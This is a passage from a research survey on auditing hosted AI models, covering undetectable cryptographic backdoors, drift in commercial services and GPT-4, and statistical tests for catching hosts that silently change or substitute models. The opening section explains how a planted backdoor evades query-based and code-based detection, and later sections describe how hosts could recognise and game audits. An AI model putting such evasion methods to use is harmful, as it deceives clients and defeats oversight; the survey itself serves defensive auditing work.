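The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they do, and much of modern cryptography depends on it, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also assumes that the client has limited computing power and that each input has room for a signature. The client could still succeed by a lucky guess, but the chance is negligible.

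A client can't detect this alteration by sending queries, even if it can compare the answers with those of a trusted copy of the original model. Reading the altered model's code doesn't help it find a query that would reveal the change, because the code contains only the public key. Sensitive samples, border markers and PublicCheck therefore all fail to detect the alteration.

Someone who can open the hosted file can detect the change by comparing it with a trusted copy, because the altered model contains extra parts for checking signatures. A proof of computation tied to the original weights would also reveal the change once a triggered input arrived. A client with neither option could log real queries and rerun them on its own copy, since the attacker has to send a triggered input to use the backdoor. However, rerunning queries takes a lot of computation, and a client who reran 1% of its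 traffic would have only a 1% chance of catching a single use.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that clients who can see all the weights but have no trusted copy may be unable to detect tampering. The proof covers certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. A dishonest trainer can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers, and no efficient method can then tell the network from an honestly trained one. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For another, it assumes that finding a faint pattern hidden in random data is hard.

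That second result compares the backdoored network with what honest training might have produced, not with a particular original, so it concerns clients who pay someone else to train a model. But an owner who uploads a finished model and keeps a copy can detect any change to the weights by comparing the copy with the hosted file, if the owner can get that file back and be sure it is the one in use.

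Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a way to weaken a backdoor without finding it. For models that return a number, the client can send several copies of each input with random noise added and average the answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's changes to the input, those changes have little effect on the average. More noise also makes the answers to unaltered inputs less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise the client adds can design a backdoor that survives it.

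## From 2020: services that change while their name stays the same

Sensitive samples and border markers were designed to catch an attacker or a cheating host. For most clients, a hosted model was more likely to change because its provider updated it. Researchers use the term "drift" for this kind of change, in which the same input could get a different answer from one month to the next while the address and the price stayed the same.

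### Commercial classifiers from 2020 to 2022

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Did the Model Change?*, measured drift by sending the same labelled data to commercial services in spring 2020 and again a year later. They covered three tasks: recognising spoken commands, judging whether a review is favourable, and reading the emotion on a face. For each task they tested three services on four datasets, which makes 36 combinations. Accuracy changed by more than 1% in 12 of them.

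On one set of spoken digits, IBM's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 91.2%, partly because the service had begun to transcribe "four" as "five". On another set, Google's accuracy rose from 30.1% to 54.3%. The recordings were identical in both years, so the services must have changed.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *HAPI*, extended the record to 2022 and added three harder tasks: tagging objects in pictures, reading text in photographs, and finding names in documents. They published 1,761,417 answers from 63 combinations of service and dataset, and found shifts in more than 60% of the combinations. IBM's accuracy on the first set of digits had returned to 98.5% by 2022, so a client who compared only 2020 with 2022 would have missed the dip. Prices hardly changed in those years.

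Changes in accuracy also understate how many answers change. Amazon's service for judging reviews changed about 10% of its answers on 25,000 film reviews, while accuracy fell by about one point. There are just two labels, so every changed answer either corrects a mistake or makes a new one. On these figures, Amazon's updates corrected roughly 1,100 answers and made roughly 1,400 correct answers wrong. A client whose reviews resembled those 1,400 would have seen accuracy fall by far more than one point.

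Confidence values drifted separately from labels. Between 2020 and 2021, Microsoft's average confidence on one set of spoken digits rose by 31.7 points, even though its accuracy fell slightly. Chen and colleagues point out that after such an update, a firm that accepts answers above 90% confidence and sends the rest to a human will send fewer to the human, even though the answers it newly accepts are no more reliable than before.

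Repeating such measurements costs money, because providers charge for every query. *Did the Model Change?* therefore includes a method called MASA, which spends queries where they are most informative. It sorts the test data into groups by true label and difficulty, and gives each group an uncertainty score

$$\sigma^2 = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the group to which the service gives label $j$. If the service labels every dog picture "dog", the score is 0, and a couple of queries are enough. If it labels cat pictures "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half, the score is 0.5. The best plan gives each group queries in proportion to its size times $\sigma$. MASA doesn't know $\sigma$ at the start, so it sends two queries to each group and revises its estimates after every answer. To reach a given precision it needed at least 50% fewer queries than random sampling in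 many cases, and up to 90% fewer.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who had worked on both studies, then turned to language models. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), they compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They asked both models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, telling them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's improved.

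The first version of the study had reported a larger fall in accuracy, from 97.6% to 2.4%, which Futurism and others took as confirmation that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers in that version were prime, so the right answer was always yes. When they tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March model still said "prime" nearly every time, and the June model nearly always said "not prime". Both models either listed the divisors to try or skipped the reasoning, and neither did the divisions. On this reading, the update had changed which answer GPT-4 tended to guess.

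The later version of the study used equal numbers of primes and non-primes, which answers part of the objection. The June score of 51.1% fits the criticism well, because a model that gave the same answer every time would score about that. The March score of 84.0% fits it less well, because always answering "prime" would also score 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30, and an easier set of non-primes might explain the difference.

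They argue more broadly that an update is much more likely to change how a model responds than what it can do. A model acquires its abilities in pre-training, which takes months and costs too much to repeat. The company then adjusts the model's behavior by fine-tuning, which is cheap enough to do regularly.

Chen and colleagues gave 50 easy programming problems to GPT-4 and submitted its replies unedited to an automatic judge. The share that ran and passed fell from 52% with the earlier model to 10% with the June model, which had wrapped its code in the marks that chat windows use to format it. Those marks are not valid code. When Chen and colleagues removed them, the June model's share was 70%, still above the earlier model's 52%. The programs had improved, but a client whose software ran the replies directly would have seen most of them fail.

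Some changes went beyond formatting. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in an opinion survey in March and 22.1% in June. The share it answered of a set of sensitive questions fell from 21% to 5%, and it became more resistant to one well-known trick for getting round its refusals. Random variation can't explain shifts of this size. When Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the survey, its answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions in March and 7.0% in June, but 27% of its opinions changed between the two versions.

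The study therefore gives good evidence that a service's behaviour can change substantially in three months, but only weak evidence that GPT-4 lost any ability. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such a change is enough to break a product. A firm that has spent weeks finding a working prompt gains little from knowing that a different prompt would still bring out the same ability.

Comparing two versions three months apart can't show whether a service also changes from day to day. *ChatLog* (2023), an early attempt to find out, recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks every month, and to some of them every day.

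### Prompts that stopped working

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied model updates from the viewpoint of a firm that uses a language model to find abusive comments. They wrote four prompts: a short instruction, the same instruction placed after the comment, a detailed description of abuse, and the short instruction with two examples. They tested each prompt on five GPT-3.5 models released between March 2022 and September 2023, using 1,000 comments from news sites and 174 discussions from GitHub, where programmers share code.

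If every move from an older model to a newer one counts as a possible update, there are 80 combinations of update, prompt and dataset. Accuracy fell in 47 of them (58.8%), usually by more than five percentage points. The best prompt also changed between models. On the news comments, the detailed description gave the best results with the first four models, but with the fifth it scored 73.3%, compared with 82.0% for the prompt with examples.

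Most of these moves were between models with different names, which a client would have chosen or at least heard about. The only silent one came when OpenAI replaced the March 2023 version behind the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" with the June version. On the news comments, accuracy then fell by 9.6 points with the short instruction and rose by 4.1 with the prompt that included examples. Accuracy fell in three of the eight combinations of prompt and dataset, so the silent update did less harm than the figure of 58.8% suggests.

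The accuracy figures for the news comments can also mislead, because only 41 of the 1,000 comments were abusive. A program that called every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, more than any of the models. Ma and colleagues report a similar pattern with the F-score, on which such a program can't get the highest score.

The changes also affected cases where the models' confidence was high. Ma and colleagues measured confidence by asking for each answer 20 times, and found that 63.8% of the newly wrong answers came from cases where the model gave the same answer every time. On GitHub, 90% of the newly wrong answers concerned abusive discussions, which made up less than half the data. They recommend that clients keep separate test sets for the kinds of input they care about, and rerun them with every prompt whenever the model changes.

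### What a dated name fixes

To follow that advice, a client has to know when the model changes. Providers help by giving each version its own name, often with a date in it, so a client can keep using one version until it has tested the next.

Naming rules differ between companies. At OpenAI, "gpt-5-2025-08-07" is one dated version, and "gpt-5" is a second name for the same model. Google Cloud has offered aliases that move to each new stable version of its Gemini models, so the model can change while the client's code stays the same. Anthropic put dates in its names until late 2025. Its newer models have undated names such as "claude-opus-5-5", but Anthropic promises to keep the weights behind each name fixed. Clients can't tell from the form of a name whether the model behind it will change, so they have to read each provider's rules.

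Companies eventually retire every model, because old ones take up machines they want for new ones. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and perhaps two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster timetable. GPT-5 will shut down on 11 December 2026, exactly six months after the notice. GPT-4.1 got only three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for public models. It gave notice for Claude Opus 4.5 on 23 November 2026, with retirement on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. These dates apply where Anthropic runs the machines. Amazon Bedrock sets its own dates, so the same model may remain available longer there.

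Requests for a retired model fail with an error at both Google Cloud and Anthropic. This is inconvenient, but the client notices the change, which it may not when an alias starts pointing to a different model.

A dated name fixes the weights if the host keeps its promise, but the host can still change the software and hardware, which can also alter answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain one reason why a language model's answers vary even when the host always picks the most probable token. A host processes requests from many clients in batches, and batch size affects how the chips do the arithmetic and therefore how they round the results. A tiny difference in rounding can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is picked, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

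Some hosts return each answer with a code that identifies the set-up that produced it. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) tests how useful these codes are. OpenAI's code took 19 different values in one day, and pairs of answers with the same code agreed slightly less often (85.4%) than pairs with different codes (88.4%). DeepSeek's code stayed constant, but repeated answers agreed fully only 87.9% of the time. A client who wants to know whether an endpoint has changed therefore has to measure the answers and allow for the variation that already existed.

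### Stability Monitor

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, Stability Monitor, that does this for any language-model endpoint using only ordinary requests.

The tool first makes a fingerprint of the endpoint. It sends each prompt in a fixed set many times, for a total of 800 requests, and gets answers of a few tokens. It then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The fingerprint is the collection of these lists, grouped by prompt.

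Every few hours the tool makes a new fingerprint and compares it with the first. For each prompt it computes the energy distance

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two answers from the old fingerprint, $Y$ and $Y'$ are two from the new one, and $\mathbb{E}\|\cdot\|$ is the average distance between them. The formula asks whether answers from different fingerprints lie further apart than answers from the same one. The tool adds up the results for all the prompts.

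For example, suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and two answers are 0 apart if they match and 1 apart if they differ. The endpoint used to answer "Sydney" a quarter of the time and "Canberra" otherwise, but now it answers "Sydney" three quarters of the time. An old and a new answer differ with probability 0.625, and two old answers, or two new ones, differ with probability 0.375. The energy distance is therefore $2 \times 0.625 - 0.375 - 0.375 = 0.5$. It would be 0 if the proportions had stayed the same.

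Samples vary by chance, so the tool has to estimate how large a distance an unchanged endpoint could produce. It uses a permutation test, which mixes the old and new answers together, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the distance again. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of splits with a distance at least as large as the real one. With four answers on each side in the example, one "Sydney" against three, 34 of the 70 possible splits have a distance that large. The p-value is 0.49, so the client can't tell whether the endpoint changed. With 20 answers on each side, 5 against 15, it is about 0.004.

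To limit false alarms over repeated checks, the tool converts the p-values into e-values, a measure of evidence designed for repeated looks at the data, and accumulates them. When the total passes a set threshold, the tool declares a change event and uses the latest fingerprint as its new baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tested this on an endpoint of their own, with a fingerprint every hour. They made five kinds of change, one at a time:

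- a model of another family (Qwen to Llama);
- a newer version (Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, both very small models);
- different software for running the same model (vLLM to Transformers);
- quantization of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model from 16 bits to 8;
- a temperature of 0.6 instead of 0.7.

The tool detected each of the first four interventions with the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect the change of temperature. It reported one change event for each intervention and none before it, but it had made only a few fingerprints by then, so this is little evidence about its false-alarm rate over months of use.

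### One model at several hosts

In November 2025 Leshin and colleagues monitored several companies hosting Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot's own endpoint was stable throughout, while DeepInfra's was the least stable, with a change event after nearly every fingerprint. Fingerprints taken over two days also differed so consistently between hosts that the tool could identify which host a fingerprint came from by finding its closest match.

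None of this shows that DeepInfra served the wrong model. If a host spreads requests over different kinds of machine, its mixture of answers can change every few hours even when the weights stay the same. In December the tool flagged another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. Nobody could have distinguished that change from a model substitution using the fingerprints alone.

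Like the online shop's saved scores, a steady record can't show that the host served the right model on the first day. Researchers were at the same time developing comparisons with the published weights, which address that case.

### Border inputs

A fingerprint of 800 requests every few hours is a lot for a client with many endpoints to watch. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that uses 15 requests. Two of these colleagues, Le Merrer and Trédan, had earlier tested classifiers with images close to the border between two labels, and B3IT applies the same idea to text.

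A border input is a prompt whose two most probable first tokens are tied. If a slight retraining raises the score of one of them by 0.01, its probability at temperature 1 goes from 0.5 to 0.5025, and a client would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At temperature 0.001, its probability goes to 0.99995, so the other token almost never appears. When one token is already clearly ahead, the same small change has no visible effect at low temperature. Chauvin and colleagues prove in general that, as the temperature approaches zero, the strength of the signal grows without limit for border inputs and vanishes for all other prompts.

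Exact ties would almost never occur if hosts didn't store scores with limited precision and rounding didn't vary with the batch. To find them, B3IT sends short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one first token. It samples five of these prompts 50 times each for a baseline, then three times each at every check. A prompt that still gives both tokens equally often has a one in four chance of returning the same token all three times, so the chance that all five prompts do so is about one in a thousand.

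In tests on altered copies of nine open models, B3IT gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best earlier method that used only the text of answers reached 88% and would cost $67 a year. B3IT did nearly as well when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. The comparison did not include Stability Monitor.

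The group then watched 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One had a public explanation. On 29 January 2026, Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion, and had announced this in its changelog. A client who hadn't read the changelog could get the different model under the old name without knowing it.

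B3IT depends on settings that hosts can withdraw. The group searched 131 endpoints and found border inputs at 78% of them. It could not use two endpoints at Amazon Bedrock because they hide the model's reasoning, which includes the first token. Anthropic has since removed the temperature setting from the newest version of its interface, and its recent models accept only the default value in older versions. Border inputs are also specific to one model, so the client may have to look for new ones after a large change, while Stability Monitor's prompts can stay the same.

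### Tracking log probabilities

Where a host returns log probabilities, a client can test for changes with even less text. Chauvin and colleagues' earlier method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These vary between requests, so the method averages them over many. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the tokens' old and new averages. As in Stability Monitor, a permutation test checks whether it is larger than chance would produce.

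This method ranked changed models above unchanged ones 91.5% of the time in a test on 290 altered copies of five open models. Sending one request an hour cost $0.14 a year.

| | Stability Monitor | B3IT | Log-probability tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Short answers to fixed prompts | First tokens of answers to border inputs | Log probabilities of the first token |
| Requests | 800 per fingerprint | 15 per check | 1 an hour, compared in groups of 24 |
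| What the host must allow | Ordinary requests | Low temperature and a visible first token | Log probabilities |

The group applied it to 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months in 2025. With a strict threshold, it found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to four of the providers about earlier cases. Two did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Without confirmation from the providers, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 37 were changes to the weights and how many were changes to the software. One, at the host Chutes, was probably a change to the tokenizer, since the tokens changed but their probabilities did not.

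Only 23% of the endpoints that the group could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. The test is also easy to recognise, since few customers send a single "x" and ask for one token. A host could store the old log probabilities and return them for such requests. The client would then have to use longer and more varied prompts. A host can also refuse requests for so little output. On 24 September 2025, within a single hour, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own interface.

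## 2024 to 2026: testing whether a host serves the model it names

Monitoring methods such as B3IT, which Chauvin and colleagues tried on endpoints from 34 providers, can show that an endpoint has changed, but the client has to assume that the endpoint served the named model on the first day. If the model is open, the client can check this by running the published weights as a reference model and comparing its answers with the endpoint's.

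Many companies now sell access to the same open models. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, counted 51 managed platforms and 28 routers in January 2026. Clients can learn little from price about what each of them runs. According to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), hosts mostly charge within 5% of the official price for popular models, while their speed varies much more. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare language models, warns that some hosts reached through OpenRouter may serve versions at a precision of 8 bits or fewer without clearly disclosing it. If they do, visitors to the site may be judging a different version from the one named on the screen.

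### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned the comparison with a reference copy into a statistical test. The client sends a set of prompts several times to both the endpoint and its own copy of the model, using the same settings, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

Counting identical answers doesn't work, because even one model rarely writes the same long answer twice. Gao and colleagues therefore count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

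$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}.$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and the test pads shorter answers to reach it. This kind of similarity function is called a kernel, and this one is the Hamming kernel.

The test statistic is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For one prompt, with $N$ answers from the client's copy in the set $P$ and $N$ from the endpoint in the set $Q$, it is

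$$\widehat{\text{MMD}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\left[\sum_{P} k(y, y') + \sum_{Q} k(y, y')\right] - \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{y \in P}\sum_{y' \in Q} k(y, y').$$

The first two sums run over pairs of different answers within a set, counting each pair in both orders. The formula compares similarity within the sets with similarity between them. Stability Monitor's energy distance makes a similar comparison using distances.

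Suppose each letter is a token, the client's copy returns "abc" and "abd", and the endpoint returns "axc" and "axy". The copy's two answers match in two positions, and so do the endpoint's. Counting each pair in both orders gives 4 per pair, so the first part of the formula is $(4+4)/2 = 4$. Between the sets, "abc" and "axc" match in two positions and each of the other three pairs matches in one, for a total of 5. The second part is $(2/4) \times 5 = 2.5$, and subtracting it from the first gives an estimate of 1.5.

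The client can test whether 1.5 is large by shuffling the answers, as in Stability Monitor's permutation test. There are only three ways to divide these four answers into two pairs, and they give 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The real division gives the largest value, but this would happen by chance one time in three, so the client needs more answers.

Gao and colleagues measured how reliably their test could detect changes to five open models. They quantized the weights to 8 or 4 bits, or added a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks the text's source. They prompted the models with 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and collected answers of up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 requests, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a change) of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. More than half the time, it could also detect that a model had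 been trained for only 42 further steps. When they swapped one model for another, the test caught every swap except some within the Llama family, such as Llama-3.1 8B for Llama-3.1 70B, where its power was 75%.

### Thirty-one endpoints in the summer of 2024

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies and offering four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights, so that a host using ordinary 16-bit precision would pass. They ran each test ten times and counted a difference only if at least five runs detected one. An audit cost less than a dollar.

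Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks AI and Replicate. Those at Azure, DeepInfra, Anyscale and Together AI passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper discloses this and adds that none of the hosts saw the results before publication.)

Some differences were large. The estimated distance between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and the published weights was 0.03, about the same as between that model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Perplexity had not necessarily switched to another company's model. In the sample that Gao and colleagues print, Perplexity's three answers all continue a book reference with the same publisher and year, while those from the published weights vary. A temperature below the one requested would make the answers vary less.

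The audit is good evidence that 11 endpoints behaved differently from the published weights that summer, but it can't show why. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that alters answers, and one of them, Together AI, disclosed quantization and still passed.

### Quantized and mixed substitutes

Cai and colleagues tried several kinds of test on the substitutes that a cost-cutting host would be most likely to use.

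Researchers first asked models directly what they were. Models usually named their family and developer, but gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time, and a hidden system prompt could change even the name they gave.

Text classifiers could not tell four models from their 8-bit quantized versions, even after training on 10,000 answers from each version. Their accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing, so quantization evidently leaves a model's style intact. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models of one series about 80% of the time.

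Benchmark scores hardly moved either. Llama-3 70B scored 78.17 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84.

The MMD test did somewhat better. On smaller models, its power against 8-bit versions stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, the false-alarm rate. Its power was higher on two models with 70 billion weights when every answer came from the 8-bit version, but it fell to about 5% when only one answer in five did, so a flag was then no evidence of substitution.

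Mixing weakens the test so much because MMD is a squared distance. If the substitute gives a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers, the distribution moves $\varepsilon$ of the way towards the substitute's, so the squared distance is $\varepsilon^2$ of what it would be if the substitute gave every answer. If the substitute gives one answer in five, the squared distance is 4% of that value.

A host can also treat requests differently if it recognises them as a test. Well-known benchmark questions and fixed lists of prompts are the easiest to recognise, so passing a test that uses them is weak evidence of which model answers the client's other requests. Prompts that resemble the client's real traffic give better evidence.

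### Ranking each answer against local ones

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test, known as RUT, that uses ordinary prompts and sends each one only once. The prompts come from real conversations between people and ChatGPT. For each one, the client does the following:

1. It gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from its own copy of the model.
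2. It gives every answer a score. At each position, the copy ranks its whole vocabulary from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. An answer made up entirely of first choices scores 0.
3. It finds where the endpoint's answer falls among the local ones. If 30 of the 100 local answers have lower scores, the result is 0.30. (A random number settles ties.)

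If the endpoint runs the same model, these results spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cluster of results near 1 would mean that the endpoint keeps returning words to which the reference model assigns low probability. The client uses the Cramér–von Mises test to measure how uneven the results are across all the prompts.

With 100 prompts, the client pays for 100 requests but has to generate 10,000 answers itself. The client also needs the model's weights, so the method doesn't work for closed models.

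Zhu and colleagues varied the substituted share from none to all and averaged each test's power over that range. Against a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma-2 9B, RUT averaged 0.39 and MMD 0.21. On a small Llama model they were almost level, at 0.64 and 0.63. Neither test was much use against 8-bit versions, with averages of at most 0.16 on these prompts and 0.25 on programming and mathematics problems. Zhu and colleagues used small models and only 100 requests, but their result agrees with the low figures that Cai and colleagues found. The 77.4% in *Model Equality Testing* is therefore a poor guide to how often a client would detect 8-bit weights.

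The two tests gave different results for one commercial endpoint, a Mistral model at Hugging Face. MMD flagged it in every trial and RUT in 19% of them. The endpoint omitted the space at the start of each answer. MMD's Hamming kernel compares answers position by position, so one missing character shifts all the others and eliminates most of the matches. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, MMD flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials.

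### Why honest hosts give different answers

A missing space is one of many harmless differences between hosts. The most basic comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. To save time, different programs for running language models add numbers in different orders.

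Pape and colleagues measured the effect of the serving program alone. They ran five open models with five serving programs and a reference program, using the same weights, prompts and graphics processor and always choosing the most probable token. On a set of school mathematics problems, one reasoning model got 78.5% right with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, one of the five serving programs. This 16.6-point gap was the largest in the main experiment, and the largest on another type of graphics processor was 17.2 points. For three of the five models, scores on the same problems differed by at most 0.4 points across all the programs.

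Pape and colleagues traced some of the differences to programs that, by default, adjust the model's scores before choosing a token. A host can correct this once it knows about the adjustment. They traced the others to speed optimisations that alter the rounding, such as reusing stored calculations for the start of a prompt. A host that serves many clients can't easily give up these optimisations.

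*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, within one program, changing only the code for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, altered the text on 39% to 55% of prompts. Such differences could explain why the answers never matched exactly when Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts and to their own machines, always taking the most probable token.

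Default prompts cause larger differences. *AgentProv* describes an experiment with five small models that changed only the system prompt, to a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. The weights stayed the same, so every flag was a false alarm. Model Equality Testing raised 10 false alarms in 15 comparisons, and RUT raised 8. The single space alone made Model Equality Testing flag three of the five models.

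Hosts often depart from a model's official input format. *AgentProv* scanned 75 OpenRouter endpoints and compared the number of input tokens each one reported with the number the official format would produce. The counts differed at 44% of the endpoints, in some cases because the host had added a hidden prompt.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared 15 pairs of hosts of one open model and could tell the hosts apart in 14. They attribute the differences to quantization and low-level code. If nearly every host differs from every other, a test for exact equality with one reference copy will flag nearly all of them once there are enough answers to detect small differences.

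### API-TAIL, step by step

The October 2026 test in *API-TAIL* compares an endpoint with a range of legitimate set-ups. It relies on the fact that a changed temperature or a default prompt shifts all the answers a little, while partial substitution leaves most of them unchanged and makes a few very unusual.

The client sends 200 different prompts and gets one answer to each. It then runs the answers through its own copy of the promised model, which gives the probability of every token. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The score of an answer is

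$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}},$$

where $s_t$ is the surprisal of the token at position $t$, $H_t$ is the average surprisal that the model itself would produce there, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance.

For the model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2, the surprisals are 0.22 and 1.61, with an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.55. An answer of "Canberra" scores −0.5 and "Sydney" scores 2. One unlikely word is therefore unremarkable, but an answer that took the unlikely word at three such choices in a row would score about 3.5, which is suspicious.

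The second step adjusts for the host's temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the host would draw "Canberra" more often, and the answers as a group would look too predictable. The client recalculates all the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero. This removes most of the shift shared by the answers. It has little effect on the score of an answer from another model, which tends to look strange at any temperature.

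In the third step, the client counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, it runs its own copy of the model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which vary in temperature, default prompt, penalty for repeated words and numerical precision. For each configuration, it finds a count that an audit of an honest host would exceed at most 5% of the time, and it uses the largest of these as the threshold. In the experiments, the threshold was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

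TokenRhythm measured the false-alarm rate on 26 endpoints that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, another open model. It used short answers with fixed settings and longer ones with each host's defaults, and the rate never exceeded 6.9%. It treated the endpoints as honest based on the hosts' documentation and a brief check that they obeyed the temperature setting, but nobody inspected the hosts' machines. If the test had not included the penalties, it would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 26.9% of the time on short answers.

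TokenRhythm measured its test's power, the chance of detecting a substitution, by mixing real answers from substitute models into answers from the promised one. With one request in ten substituted, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the promised model. Two of those three used short answers, and their power rose from 0.33 and 0.42 to 0.62 and 0.71 with 400 requests.

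The remaining setting used long answers that the developer's own platform had produced with its default settings. The test's power never exceeded 0.07 there, even when the old release handled a quarter of the requests, or about 50 of 200. The number of answers that looked unusual seldom passed the threshold of 5, which implies that fewer than one in ten of the old release's answers looked unusual. A larger sample at the same threshold for oddness would therefore not have helped much, and the client would need a different kind of evidence.

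Because the test allows for honest variation, it also accepts some differences a client may care about. The legitimate configurations include 8-bit and 4-bit weights, and three endpoints that served Qwen at 4 bits almost never triggered the test. A client who was promised 16-bit weights would need another test to check for them.

The older tests performed poorly when TokenRhythm tested them with the same range of legitimate configurations. Neither Model Equality Testing nor RUT ever detected, from 200 requests, that one in ten had gone to a substitute model. TokenRhythm had adapted both tests to fit its budget, which may have weakened them. It also ran Model Equality Testing with ten answers per prompt, closer to the original design, but the test still had no power against two substitutes that handled a quarter of the requests.

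An *API-TAIL* audit costs less than $0.16 in requests, plus two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

### How many requests a client needs

Zhang and colleagues calculate how large an audit needs to be before it begins. Their method, IRIS, asks an endpoint for short random strings, such as a series of digits. Language models are bad at producing random numbers, and the digits and runs they overuse differ from model to model. A classifier learns these patterns from trusted endpoints, then flags answers that the promised model would hardly ever give.

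Suppose a host sends a share $\varepsilon$ of requests to a substitute, and a substitute's answer gives itself away with probability $q$. As with independent queries to a classifier, the chance that $m$ requests all miss the substitution is $(1 - \varepsilon q)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon q m}$. To keep this below $\delta$, the client needs

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

requests, rounded up. If the host substitutes one request in ten, half of the substitute's answers give themselves away and the client accepts a 5% risk of missing it, then $m = \ln 20 / (0.1 \times 0.5) = 59.9$, or 60 requests.

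The formula assumes that a single odd answer is enough to flag the endpoint, so the genuine model must almost never give one. For a false-alarm rate of 5% over 60 requests, at most about one in 1,200 of its answers can be odd. The client would have to collect thousands of answers from the genuine model to confirm this.

If the named model's own answers look odd more often, the client has to compare the rate of odd answers with the rate expected from that model. For models that are hard to tell apart, the number of requests needed then grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of answers that come from a substitute. Halving that share quadruples the number of requests instead of doubling it.

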